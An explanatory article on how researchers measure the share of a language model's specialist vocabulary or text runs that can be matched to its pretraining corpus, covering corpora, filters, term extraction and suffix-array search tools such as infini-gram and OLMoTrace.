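# Tracing a language model's specialist vocabulary to its pretraining text: how attribution rates are measured

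## Language models, their training text and what attribution means

An attribution rate is the share of a language model's output, counted in specialist terms or short runs of text, that researchers can match to the text the model learned from. In a typical study, researchers have a model write about a subject such as genetics, collect the technical terms it uses, search the training text for each one and report the fraction found. People use the rate as evidence of whether a model repeats its training text or composes something new, and sometimes of whose writing deserves credit for a passage. The rate depends a good deal on what researchers decide before they search, such as which terms to include and what qualifies as a match.

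### Tokens and probabilities

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "so long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a 44% probability of coming next and "the" 33%. To generate text, the program draws a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

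"Word" is a simplification here, because models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are a single token, but Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein, including three for "Energieinhalt" (energy content). Specialist English terms are often split in the same way. The list of possible tokens is fixed and fairly short (about 50,000 entries for the Pythia models described below), so it can't include every drug or gene name, and a model has to write many of them in pieces.

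At each step the network gives every token in its list a raw score, *z*. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, write out the usual conversion from scores to probabilities:

$$P(\text{token } i \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + e^{z_2/T} + \dots + e^{z_n/T}}$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the score of token *i*, *n* is the number of tokens in the list, and *T* is the temperature, a setting the user picks. With *T* = 1, a token that scores one point above another is 2.7 times as likely; at *T* = 0.7, the value Wuhrmann and colleagues chose, it is about 4.2 times as likely. The probability of a term that spans several tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step. A drug name made of three tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, therefore has a probability of about 0.73.

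A language model learns to score possible next tokens during pretraining. It works through a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to give more probability to the tokens that really came next. The final parameters contain no record of which document changed which parameter, so attribution needs a separate search of the corpus.

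### Which corpora anyone can search

The companies behind the leading models do not publish their training text. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) noted in *Dolma* that developers of commercial models disclose little or nothing about their training data, not even the size of the corpus, and that the makers of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen released their models but not the data. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) still describe commercial services the same way in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*. Direct measurements of attribution rates therefore come from research models whose makers also published the corpus.

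Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, give an idea of what a published corpus adds. They tested OLMo 2, an open model, on multiple-choice questions built from its own training text and on questions about events after its release. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, got 80% to 83% of the first kind right and about 44% of the second. Without the corpus, a correct answer from either set would look the same. (The gap is partly built in: the team had dropped from the second set every question that any of three OLMo 2 models could answer in open-ended form.)

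Two families of corpora and models matter most, and the older is built on the Pile, a corpus from the research group EleutherAI. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources. The mix is unusually rich in specialist vocabulary. Biomedical papers, abstracts and grant summaries make up nearly 18% of it, about as much as its filtered crawl of the web, and it also includes arXiv papers, patents, court opinions and Wikipedia. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents 16 models trained on this text, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size has two versions, one trained on the Pile as it stands and one trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed.

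The Allen Institute for AI built the other family, OLMo. Its Dolma corpus, made for these models, holds about three trillion tokens in 4.4 billion documents. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's newer models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters and use a different collection, Dolma 3 Mix.

| Corpus | Models | Tokens | General web pages | Scholarly text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
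| The Pile | Pythia | 334 billion | 28% | 27% |
| Dolma | OLMo | 3.06 trillion | 81% | 2% |
| Dolma 3 Mix | Olmo 3 | 5.93 trillion | 76% | 14% |

Shares for the Pile are measured in bytes, and the others in tokens. Dolma is about thirteen times the size of the Pile on disk but has only about one and a half times as much scholarly text. A rare term from nuclear physics is therefore likely to appear far fewer additional times in Dolma than the difference in total size suggests.

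Even a published corpus differs slightly from the text a model was trained on. Biderman and colleagues stopped training the standard Pythia models after about 300 billion of the Pile's 334 billion tokens. Roughly a tenth of the Pile was therefore never used, and a search of the whole corpus can match a word to a document that played no part in training. For this reason, they urge researchers to count with the project's own data-loading code. Filtering also affects word counts. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues kept only web pages that a classifier scored as probably English, which cut 62% of the web data by size. A Vietnamese dish discussed mostly in Vietnamese will therefore look rarer in Dolma than it is on the web.

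### Counting words and comparing meanings

Term frequency is the number of times a term occurs in a document or in a whole corpus. If "plasmid" appears nine times in a genetics paper, its term frequency there is nine. Document frequency is the number of documents that contain the term at least once, so the same paper adds only one to the document frequency of "plasmid". The two counts can differ widely. One long patent might repeat the name of an obscure compound four hundred times, and the compound would look well covered by term frequency but almost absent by document frequency.

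Counting each distinct document once understates how often words from repeated sources appear in training. A full pass over the Pile includes Wikipedia three times and PubMed Central's biomedical papers twice. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the best-rated web pages up to seven times.

TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) combines the two measures to pick out words that are typical of a document and uncommon elsewhere. In its basic form, for a term *t*, a document *d* and a corpus of *N* documents,

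$$\text{tf-idf}(t,d) = \text{tf}(t,d) \times \log\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)}$$

Suppose a paper on fusion uses "tokamak" (a type of reactor) and "energy" ten times each, and that in a corpus of a million documents "tokamak" occurs in 1,000 and "energy" in 100,000. With base-10 logarithms, "tokamak" scores 30 and "energy" 10. Some versions first take a logarithm of the raw count to reduce its effect. The formula doesn't account for meaning, so an author's unusual surname or a recurring typing error can score as high as a real technical term.

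Counting this way also treats every spelling as a separate item. The usual remedy is an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the meaning of a word or a longer text. A program computes it from which words appear near each other. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the cookery word "ongchoi" as an example. A reader who doesn't know the word can guess that it is a leafy green if it appears near "garlic", "rice" and "salty", as "spinach" and "chard" also do. The vectors for "ongchoi" and "spinach" end up close together for the same reason.

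The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, gives it as the inner product of two vectors divided by the length of each:

$$\cos(\vec v,\vec w)=\frac{\vec v\cdot\vec w}{|\vec v|\,|\vec w|}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. Dividing by length stops frequent words from looking close to everything. Jurafsky and Martin give counts of how often a few words occur near "computer", "data" and "pie" in Wikipedia. On those counts, the cosine is 0.996 for "digital" and "information" but 0.018 for "cherry" and "information". Current embeddings come from neural networks and have far more dimensions, which people can't easily interpret, but the cosine works the same way.

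Words from the same subject can be related without being similar in this sense. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "scalpel" and "surgeon". Anyone who sorts terms by subject has to decide whether to measure similarity or relatedness.

### Three questions about one word

In cryptography, a salt is a random value that a program adds to a password before scrambling it, so that two people with the same password get different stored values. Suppose a model writes, in a passage on password storage, that a website should add a salt.

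The word "salt" occurs in the pretraining corpus, mostly in recipes. A study that checks only whether a word occurs will count "salt" as attributed, even if the matching documents are about cooking and don't use the word in its specialist sense.

If attribution requires documents to link the word to the subject at hand, only those that use "salt" in connection with passwords count, and the number falls steeply. The count then also depends on judgement, because someone has to decide how close to "password" the word must appear, or how high the cosine must be.

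Did those documents cause the model to write it? No search can settle that. Let *D* be the corpus and *S* the set of documents about password salts. The quantity of interest is

$$p_{D}(\text{salt} \mid \text{context}) - p_{D \setminus S}(\text{salt} \mid \text{context})$$

or the drop in the word's probability if someone trained the model again without *S*. If the probability fell from 0.60 to 0.05, the documents mattered. If it only fell to 0.58, the model could evidently pick up the usage elsewhere, perhaps from program code. The choice of *S* makes a difference too. When a thousand pages explain the same thing, removing any one of them may change nothing, although removing them all would.

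Similarity-based attribution searches for training text that resembles the output, by exact wording or by embedding, to establish whether a term occurs there and whether it is linked to a subject. Causal attribution estimates how the output would change if the training data were different. Wuhrmann and colleagues make this distinction and add that causal methods become infeasible in practice as models grow. Researchers usually test causation by retraining parts of small models or by using approximations that need less computation. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge and colleagues, 2023) calls the two kinds "corroborative" and "contributive", and both pairs of names are in use.

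Similarity and influence are easy to confuse because a matching document looks like an explanation. Wührl and colleagues stress that similarity does not indicate that the model relied on a given text, and that documents with a real causal influence may seem unconnected to the output. Measuring similarity with the model's own embeddings does not solve this problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that retrieves the training examples its model represents as most similar to an output, but expressly makes no claim that those examples influenced the output.

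Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested how far the choice of method changes the answer in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They compared twelve methods based on shared words, embeddings, the model's internal states or gradients. Gradient methods estimate how training on a document would shift the model, which approximates a causal test. For random pairs of documents, they checked whether one method's scores could predict which document another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Only methods of the same type consistently passed 75%, and between types only the pairing of shared words with embeddings ever passed 65%. A word search is therefore a poor substitute for a gradient method. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and the documents were fine-tuning examples, so the exact figures may not apply to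 pretraining text.

### Where else a word can come from

A term in a model's output may owe little to the pretraining corpus. The model may instead have copied it from the prompt, the text that the user supplies. Wuhrmann and colleagues prompted a Pythia model with Wikipedia passages on four scientific subjects and examined the six-token stretches that it wrote with high confidence. Of these, 21% repeated the prompt. A repeated stretch may well match the corpus too, especially when the prompt came from there, and counting that match inflates the attribution rate.

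A model could also learn a medical term during fine-tuning. After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on example questions and answers, and later on preferred responses. Researchers can check this data for Olmo 3 because Ettinger and colleagues released it. They also released the 100 billion tokens of text used in a middle stage of training, much of it exercises and reasoning that other language models wrote. That stage still trains the model to predict the next token, so its text belongs to the pretraining corpus, but it is stored in a separate collection, and a search of Dolma 3 Mix alone will miss it.

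A model can also assemble a word from pieces. The ending "-tinib" marks a class of cancer drugs, and a model trained on many such names can attach it to a plausible beginning and produce the name of a drug that does not exist. A search of the corpus for the whole name would then find nothing, even if each of its tokens occurs there millions of times.

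## The attribution rate and how filters change it

An invented drug name lowers a model's attribution rate, and how far the rate falls depends on what else the researchers count. In its general form, the rate is

$$R = \frac{M}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of eligible units in the model's output, and *M* is the number of those that have a match in the pretraining corpus. To decide which units are eligible, researchers choose a kind of unit, select those that belong to the subject, and often leave out very common or very rare ones.

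### Choosing the unit

Suppose a text uses "plasmid" nine times and a misspelt enzyme name once, and only "plasmid" occurs in the corpus. The attribution rate is 50% if we count distinct terms (one of two) and 90% if we count occurrences (nine of ten).

Real text tends to behave the same way, because the words a writer repeats are mostly common ones, which are almost always in the corpus. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared the words in standard AI test questions with samples of two web corpora. Between 94% and 96% of the distinct words occurred in the samples, but those words made up more than 99.95% of the running text. These are not attribution rates for any model, because the study used test questions rather than model output.

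Counting distinct terms is better for estimating how much of a model's vocabulary could have come from its training text, while counting occurrences is better for estimating how much of a passage consists of familiar words. Counting repeated terms can also lower the rate if the rule for a match is strict. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) traced 46% of the distinct foods that OLMo named to a link with a particular culture, but only about 4% of its responses, which mostly named foods like chicken and rice.

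A unit can also be a run of tokens. Wuhrmann and colleagues examined overlapping six-token windows of Pythia's output, cut from longer stretches by moving along one token at a time. A stretch of *L* tokens gives *L* − 5 windows, so a stretch of nine tokens counts four times and one of thirty counts 25 times. Of the 4,701 windows, 1,909 (41%) matched the corpus. Long stretches affect this rate far more than short ones. A single unusual token in the middle of a long stretch can also keep six windows from matching.

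The length of the run matters even more. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) uses runs of four to six, because almost all shorter runs occur in the corpus and very few longer ones do. The same output can therefore have a rate close to 100% or close to zero, depending on the length chosen.

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave commercial chatbots ordinary writing tasks and measured the share of each response's characters that fell inside a string of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. The average was 8% to 15%. The share of responses containing at least one match fell sharply as the minimum length increased. Almost every response contained a matching string of 30 characters, about 2.5% contained one of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained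 one of 1,000.

### A worked example

For example, if a model writes a long answer about password storage that contains 50 distinct terms, and 40 of them occur in the pretraining corpus, the attribution rate is 80%.

A researcher first applies a frequency ceiling, which drops terms too common to be informative. The ceiling removes 20 terms, including "password" and "server", and all 20 had matches. Of the 30 terms left, 20 have matches, so the rate falls to 67%.

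An embedding filter then keeps only terms whose vectors are close enough to a reference vector for cryptography. It drops ten terms from a digression about office furniture, four of which had matches. That leaves 16 matches among 20 terms, so the rate is 80% again, but it now covers only specialist terms instead of the original 50 terms of all kinds.

Finally, the researcher requires at least one of the documents containing a term to be close in meaning to the model's answer. In password storage, a "pepper" is a secret value that a program adds along with the salt. In this imaginary corpus the word occurs only in recipes, so "pepper" no longer counts as a match. Nine of the 16 matches remain and all 20 terms are still eligible, so the rate is 45%.

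| Step | Eligible terms | Matched terms | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All distinct terms | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| After the frequency ceiling | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| After the embedding filter | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| With a document close in meaning | 20 | 9 | 45% |

Suppose the 50 terms occur 200 times. The 20 common terms account for 150 of these, the other 20 matched terms for 35, and the ten unmatched terms for 15. The unfiltered rate by occurrence is 185 out of 200, or 92.5%. The frequency ceiling would remove three quarters of the occurrences and leave 35 matches out of 50, or 70%. The same answer and corpus have now produced correct rates ranging from 45% to 92.5%.

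### When a filter raises the rate

Let a filter drop *d* of the *N* eligible units (but not all of them), and let *m* of the dropped units be matched. Write *r* = *M*/*N* for the rate before the filter, *q* = *m*/*d* for the rate among the dropped units, and *r′* for the rate afterwards. Then

$$r' - r = \frac{M-m}{N-d} - \frac{M}{N} = \frac{d}{N-d}\,(r-q)$$

The fraction in front of the bracket is always positive, so the direction of the change depends only on *r* − *q*. A filter on terms raises the rate exactly when the dropped terms matched less often than the whole set. In the example, the ceiling dropped terms with a match rate of 100% from a set with a rate of 80%, which gives a change of 20/30 × (80 − 100), or about −13 points. The embedding filter dropped terms with a rate of 40% from a set with a rate of 67%, which gives 10/20 × (67 − 40), or about +13 points.

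The size of the change depends heavily on how much the filter removes. The fraction *d*/(*N* − *d*) is 1 if the filter drops half the units and 9 if it drops 90% of them. Suppose that 80% of all units match, and that the filter drops 90% of the units, which match at a rate of 78%. The remaining units then match at a rate of 98%, even though the rate among the dropped units is only 2 percentage points below the overall rate.

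The order of two filters changes how much each one seems to contribute, but not the final rate, as long as each filter applies a fixed standard to each term. If the embedding filter had come first in the example and dropped the same ten terms, it would have raised the rate from 80% to 90%, a gain of 10 points instead of 13, and the ceiling would then have brought the rate back to 80%.

A filter on documents has a simpler effect because it does not change *N*. If a term counts as matched when at least one acceptable document contains it, rejecting documents can remove a term's last match but can never create a new one, so the rate can only fall or stay the same. This is also true if a match requires ten documents, or any other fixed number. The rate can rise if a match depends on a proportion. For example, if 20 of the 1,000 documents that mention a dish connect it with Vietnam, the share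 is 2%, and discarding half of the other documents roughly doubles it.

Treating terms without an acceptable document as ineligible is an easy mistake. In the example, it would remove 11 terms from the denominator and leave nine matches out of nine. The rate would be 100% for any model and any corpus, as long as at least one term matched.

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, used a document filter to count clinical shorthand such as "CA", which can mean cancer or California. For each abbreviation, they sampled up to 500 documents containing it, used the language model GPT-4o to identify those that used it in the clinical sense, and scaled the result up to the whole corpus. They did the same with documents that also contained the spelled-out form, and for their new set of clinical terms they kept the larger of the two estimates. They estimated that Dolma has about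 12 documents in which "AVSS" means "afebrile, vital signs stable", and that the smaller web corpus C4 has none. The abbreviation appears with that meaning 10,766 times in doctors' discharge notes from one hospital database.

For short abbreviations such as "AB" and "AC", the sample often contained no clinical uses unless the spelled-out form also appeared. When a sample of 500 documents contains no clinical uses, up to about 0.6% of the documents containing the abbreviation could still be relevant, at the 95% confidence level. For an abbreviation that occurs in ten million documents, that would be up to 60,000, and a rate that treats the term as unmatched would be wrong.

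### Frequency floors and ceilings

A frequency floor drops terms that are too rare, and a ceiling drops those that are too common. The documentation of scikit-learn's *CountVectorizer*, a Python word-counting tool, defines both by document frequency. Users can set each limit as a number of documents or as a share of them. The two forms are easy to confuse, since a ceiling of 1.0 (100% of documents) keeps every term, while a ceiling of 1 keeps only terms that occur in a single document. Other tools use term frequency or TF-IDF. According to *Analysing the Impact of Removing Infrequent Words on Topic Quality* (2023), a paper on software that sorts documents by topic, there are no obvious rules for choosing the thresholds.

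Researchers also have to decide whether to count each term's frequency in the model's output, a separate collection of texts on the subject, or the pretraining corpus itself. Counting in the pretraining corpus is circular if a match means only that the term occurs there. Unmatched terms then have a frequency of zero, so even a floor of one removes them all and produces a rate of 100%. A ceiling removes only matched terms, because any term frequent enough to exceed it must occur in the corpus, so it can't raise the rate. Counting elsewhere avoids the circularity, but floors still tend to raise the rate and ceilings to lower it, because terms that are rare in one collection are usually rare in others.

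Frequency floors remove typing errors, but they also remove many real terms. *Extracting domain-specific terms using contextual word embeddings* (Repar, Lavrac and Pollak, 2025) used 12 Slovenian texts on biomechanics, linguistics, chemistry and veterinary science, in which annotators had marked every specialist term. About 62% of the 9,657 distinct terms occurred only once in the texts on their subject, so a floor of two would have removed them. An earlier Slovenian system required at least three occurrences, which less than a quarter of the annotated terms would have met. People wrote these texts, and a model might repeat terms more often. Still, a floor applied to a model's output is likely to remove names the model used only once, and these may well include names it assembled from pieces.

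Ceilings remove specialist terms that look like ordinary words. *Gene and protein nomenclature in public databases* (Fundel and Zimmer, 2006) lists genes named *leg*, *white* and *key*. The official symbol for the fruit-fly gene *Washed eye* is *We*, which becomes "we" in any program that converts text to lower case, as scikit-learn does by default. Fundel and Zimmer found that only 0.55% to 2.4% of fruit-fly gene names coincided with common English words, depending on the list and on how strictly they compared spellings. For yeast, the figure was at most 0.3%. Ceilings could remove a larger share of term occurrences if biologists write about those genes often.

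A ceiling counted in a specialist collection causes a different problem, because it can remove terms central to the subject. Almost every paper in a cryptography collection contains "encryption", so the ceiling would drop that word. TF-IDF has the same weakness. A word that occurs in every document has an inverse document frequency of log 1, or zero, so its TF-IDF score is zero however often the author uses it.

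### Stopword lists

A stopword list is a fixed list of words to ignore, such as "the" and "of". It works like a frequency ceiling, except that someone else chose which words to exclude, often for another purpose. *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages* (Nothman, Qin and Yurchak, 2018) compared 52 English lists, ranging from 24 to 988 words. Together the lists had 2,066 distinct words, but only 64 (3.1%) appeared in more than 80% of the lists, and 807 appeared in just one. Two researchers who both report having "removed stopwords" may therefore have removed quite different words.

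Some of those words are technical terms. Nothman and colleagues traced the list in scikit-learn to a research group in Glasgow but found no record of how it was built. It contained "computer" until 2011 and still contained "system" in 2018. The library's documentation now warns of known issues with its English list and recommends considering an alternative.

Omissions from the list also cause errors. The same library splits "we've" into "we" and "ve", but its list didn't include "ve" when Nothman and colleagues examined it. Such a fragment can end up among the eligible terms, and because it is very common in any corpus processed the same way, it will match and raise the attribution rate.

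A stopword list made for the subject may work better than a general one. Fan, Arora and Treude (2023), in *Stop Words for Processing Software Engineering Documents*, took 200 stopwords from 10,000 questions on the programming site Stack Overflow and tried them in three existing research tools. The tools performed better with these stopwords than with a general list on 17 of 19 measures. None of those measures was an attribution rate, so the result supports using a subject-specific list but doesn't show how much it would change the rate.

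Minimum token lengths are another common shortcut, but they can remove short scientific terms. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) leaves out stopwords and tokens of fewer than three characters when calculating its attribute rate, a measure based on a model's predicted words. This rule would exclude "pH" and "UV". The default setting in scikit-learn ignores single characters and treats punctuation as a break between words, so "Vitamin C" becomes "vitamin" and the immune protein "IL-6" becomes "il".

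### What term extraction loses

Many studies use software to find the terms in a text. The Slovenian study indicates how much this step can miss, because the software's results could be checked against the annotators' list. Repar and colleagues started with every sequence of up to 11 words and applied six simple rules. A term had to be longer than three characters. A single-word term had to be a noun. A longer term had to begin with a noun, adjective or adverb and end with a noun, and it could not contain a verb, pronoun or various other parts of speech. No term could contain a comma or underscore.

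Together the rules removed 1,011 of the 9,657 valid terms, or about one in ten, although each rule seems safe on its own. About 97% of the annotated terms were longer than three characters, and at least 94.9% of the multi-word ones ended with a noun. In English, the same rules would reject "DNA" for its length and "1,4-dioxane" for its comma. No later step can recover a rejected term, so the share that survived is the maximum recall. It was 0.91 for biomechanics and linguistics, 0.93 for chemistry and 0.86 for veterinary science. The last two figures may be swapped, as the paper gives inconsistent term counts for these subjects.

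The rules left 68,870 candidates, of which only about one in eight was a valid term. Repar and colleagues then trained a classifier to choose among them, using word frequencies, parts of speech and embeddings. It found 45% to 52% of the valid terms, depending on the subject, and 65% to 69% of its choices were valid.

Missed terms leave a range of possible attribution rates for the whole vocabulary. Suppose an extractor finds a share *c* of the valid terms (its recall), and those terms match at a rate *r*. The rate for all valid terms then lies between *cr*, if none of the missed terms match, and *cr* + (1 − *c*), if all of them do. For a measured rate of 80%, the range is 72% to 82% with a recall of 0.9 and 40% to 90% with a recall of 0.5.

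Wrongly chosen terms distort the attribution rate in both directions. The classifier mistakenly selected the Slovenian words for "year", "city" and "process", which would match almost any Slovenian corpus. Other wrong terms came from an earlier step that reduces words to their dictionary form and sometimes garbles them. It turned "mehano-sprejemniki" (mechanoreceptors) into "mehanovsprejemnik", and a search for the garbled form would probably find nothing, however often the real word occurs.

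Some of the classifier's apparent mistakes were arguably correct. In the chemistry texts, it picked the Slovenian words for "precursor" and "spectroscopy", which the annotators had not marked as terms, although they had accepted "force" and "unit". Repar and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a clear definition of a specialist term, which better software would not solve.

### What to publish with a rate

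At a minimum, a published rate needs its unit and the two counts used to calculate it, *M* and *N*, before and after each filter. Readers can then work out how often the dropped terms matched and undo the filter. The counts also show how much a single match can change the percentage. In the worked example, the final 45% is based on 20 terms, so one more match would have made it 50%.

Readers also need to know how the researchers combined results from several texts. If a model matches 40 of 50 terms in one answer and 2 of 10 in another, the average of the two rates is 50%, but the pooled rate is 42 out of 60, or 70%. If the researchers pool distinct terms, a term that appears in both answers could count once or twice.

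The description should also give the thresholds, stopword lists, software versions, rules for comparing text, and the collection in which the researchers counted frequencies. Kim and colleagues, for instance, kept capital letters because capitals help to identify proper names. Wuhrmann and colleagues disclosed that Pythia and the search index they used divide text into tokens differently, so some passages may have failed to match even though they were in the training data.

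Output that repeats text from the prompt needs its own rule. Wuhrmann and colleagues counted these repeats and reported how many there were, while Aerni and colleagues reduced the length of each matching string by the length of the longest part it shared with the prompt.

Aerni and colleagues searched ten terabytes of web text, collected up to March 2022, in place of the chatbots' undisclosed training data. They describe their rates as a lower bound, since the models may also have learned from newer or private sources. That is reasonable if the models had seen the pages that matched, but a page that was online in 2022 and never entered a model's training data would raise the measured rate.

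## Exact matching: finding a term in a very large corpus

Measuring an attribution rate requires searching the corpus for each term. Scanning hundreds of billions of tokens each time would take too long, so researchers sort the corpus once and run every search on the sorted version.

### How a suffix array counts a string

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a well-known search engine that works this way. It uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in a text, sorted by the words that follow. Take a toy corpus of seven words: "add salt then hash then add salt". A suffix is everything from one word to the end, so this corpus has seven suffixes. In alphabetical order they are:

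| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | add salt |
| 2 | 1 | add salt then hash then add salt |
| 3 | 4 | hash then add salt |
| 4 | 7 | salt |
| 5 | 2 | salt then hash then add salt |
| 6 | 5 | then add salt |
| 7 | 3 | then hash then add salt |

The suffix array is the middle column: 6, 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 3. The engine doesn't store the right-hand column, because it can look up each suffix in the text.

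Sorting puts all the suffixes that begin with the same words next to each other. To count "add salt", the program finds the first and last rows that begin with it. These are rows 1 and 2, so the count is two. To find them, the program starts in the middle, at "salt" in row 4. Since "add salt" comes earlier in the alphabet, it ignores everything below, then checks the middle of the remaining rows and repeats the process. Each step halves the number of rows left, so even a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens needs only about 40 steps. A search for "hash salt" ends between rows 2 and 3, where the phrase would be if the corpus contained it, so the count is zero.

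Infini-gram does the same with tokens, which it sorts by their ID numbers. It stores two bytes for each token and five for each entry in the suffix array. For RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index was 10 terabytes, and one machine with 128 processors built it in about two days. Counting a string took about 20 milliseconds, and strings of 1,000 tokens took no longer than strings of two. Liu and colleagues also indexed the Pile, Dolma and the web corpus C4, bringing the total to five trillion tokens.

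Reading from disk takes up most of the search time. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) rearranges the index so that each exact search needs only one disk read, which makes exact search about 33 times faster than with infini-gram.

Infini-gram returns a term frequency, so researchers who want the document frequency have to look up which document each occurrence is in. They can also add or subtract counts from separate indexes. For example, the standard Pythia models never saw a tenth of the Pile, so researchers could index that tenth separately and subtract its counts from those for the whole corpus.

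### OLMoTrace: matching a whole response

A suffix array can also find matches when nobody has chosen the terms in advance. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights passages in an OLMo model's response that occur word for word in the model's training data.

For each word of the response, OLMoTrace finds the longest span of text that starts there and occurs in the training data. A span must consist of whole words and can't continue past a full stop or a line break. The program discards any span that lies inside a longer one.

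Finding the longest matching span takes one search per starting point. Suppose a response contains "salt then add", which is not in the toy corpus. The search ends between rows 4 and 5. Because the rows are in order, no other row shares more opening words with the phrase than the better match of these two. Row 4 shares one word ("salt") and row 5 shares two ("salt then"), so the longest match is "salt then".

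Most of the spans are everyday phrases, so OLMoTrace next selects the unusual ones. It gives each span a unigram probability, which is the product of its tokens' individual frequencies:

$$P(\text{span}) = p(t_1) \times p(t_2) \times \dots \times p(t_k)$$

Here *p(t)* is the share of all training tokens that are *t*. A span of four tokens that each make up 1% of the training data has a product of 10<sup>−8</sup>. A span of two tokens that each occur once in a million has a product of 10<sup>−12</sup>, so the shorter span counts as more unusual. OLMoTrace keeps the spans with the lowest values, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the response, which is 23 spans for a response of 458 tokens.

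The program then retrieves up to ten document snippets for each span, choosing at random if there are more. It merges spans that overlap and snippets that come from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents by BM25, a refinement of TF-IDF that search engines often use. In its usual form, the score of a document *d* for a query *q* is

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t \in q}\text{idf}(t)\,\frac{\text{tf}(t,d)\,(k+1)}{\text{tf}(t,d)+k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avg}}\right)}$$

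where |*d*| is the document's length, avg is the average length, and *k* and *b* are settings, typically 1.5 and 0.75. Repeating a word helps less and less. In a document of average length, ten occurrences add only about 2.2 times as much as one. The query is the user's prompt together with the whole response, so a document ranks highly if it shares vocabulary with the entire conversation. OLMoTrace calculates the inverse document frequency from the retrieved documents alone, not from the full training data.

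The index for the largest OLMo 2 model covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training. Of these tokens, 4,575 billion come from main pretraining, 34 billion from mid-training and 1.6 billion from post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). In a test on 98 conversations, finding the spans and retrieving the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds per response. The Allen Institute has since connected the tool to Olmo 3, according to an announcement that the software developer Simon Willison quotes.

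*Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025), a thesis by both papers' lead author, gives the sources of the documents retrieved in the same test. The main pretraining stage supplied 96.7%, mid-training 0.9% and post-training 2.4%. Only about one training document in 1,900 comes from post-training, so those documents were retrieved about 45 times as often as their number would suggest. Counting them would inflate an attribution rate for the pretraining corpus.

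To check whether the documents were on topic, Liu and colleagues had a human expert rate the top five for each conversation from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). In an early version of the tool, the top document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. The team found that GPT-4o's ratings were slightly lower than the expert's but mostly agreed with them (a rank correlation of 0.73), and then used GPT-4o to rate later versions. The final version averaged 1.82 for the top document and 1.50 for the top five. Of the top five, 55% were at least on the right topic. The other 45% shared an unusual phrase word for word with the response but were about something else or only broadly related.

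The share of a response that OLMoTrace highlights is not an attribution rate, because the number of spans it keeps depends on the length of the response and not on how much of it matches. The filter also favours long spans, which averaged 10.4 tokens in Liu's thesis. A drug name made of three tokens, each with a frequency of one in 100,000, has a unigram probability of 10<sup>−15</sup>. Ten common tokens, each with a frequency of 1%, have a lower probability of 10<sup>−20</sup>, so the filter would keep them first. A rare term may therefore go unhighlighted even though it occurs in the training data. Liu and colleagues also caution against reading the documents it retrieves as causes of the response or as evidence that the response is true.

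### n-gram novelty

An n-gram is a run of *n* tokens. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) measures n-novelty, the share of a text's n-grams that do not occur in the corpus. This is one minus the match rate, so the 41% match rate that Wuhrmann and colleagues found for six-token windows corresponds to a novelty of 59%.

The paper's example treats each letter as a token. The corpus is "hello$world$", where the dollar sign marks the end of a document, and the text to test is "lloyd".

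| *n* | n-grams in "lloyd" | Not in the corpus | n-novelty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | l, l, o, y, d | y | 1/5 |
| 2 | ll, lo, oy, yd | oy, yd | 2/4 |
| 3 | llo, loy, oyd | loy, oyd | 2/3 |
| 4 | lloy, loyd | lloy, loyd | 2/2 |

One sentence in the paper defines n-novelty as the share of n-grams that "also occurred" in the corpus, which would give 4/5 for single letters. This must be a slip, because the abstract, the example and a formula in the appendix all count the n-grams that did not occur.

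Merrill and colleagues also recorded the length of the longest non-novel suffix at each token, which is the longest run of tokens ending there that occurs in the corpus. If each letter of "lloyd" is a token, the lengths are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1. At "o" the length is 3 because "llo" occurs in "hello", at "y" nothing matches, and at "d" only the letter itself matches. The mean is 1.4 and the maximum is 3.

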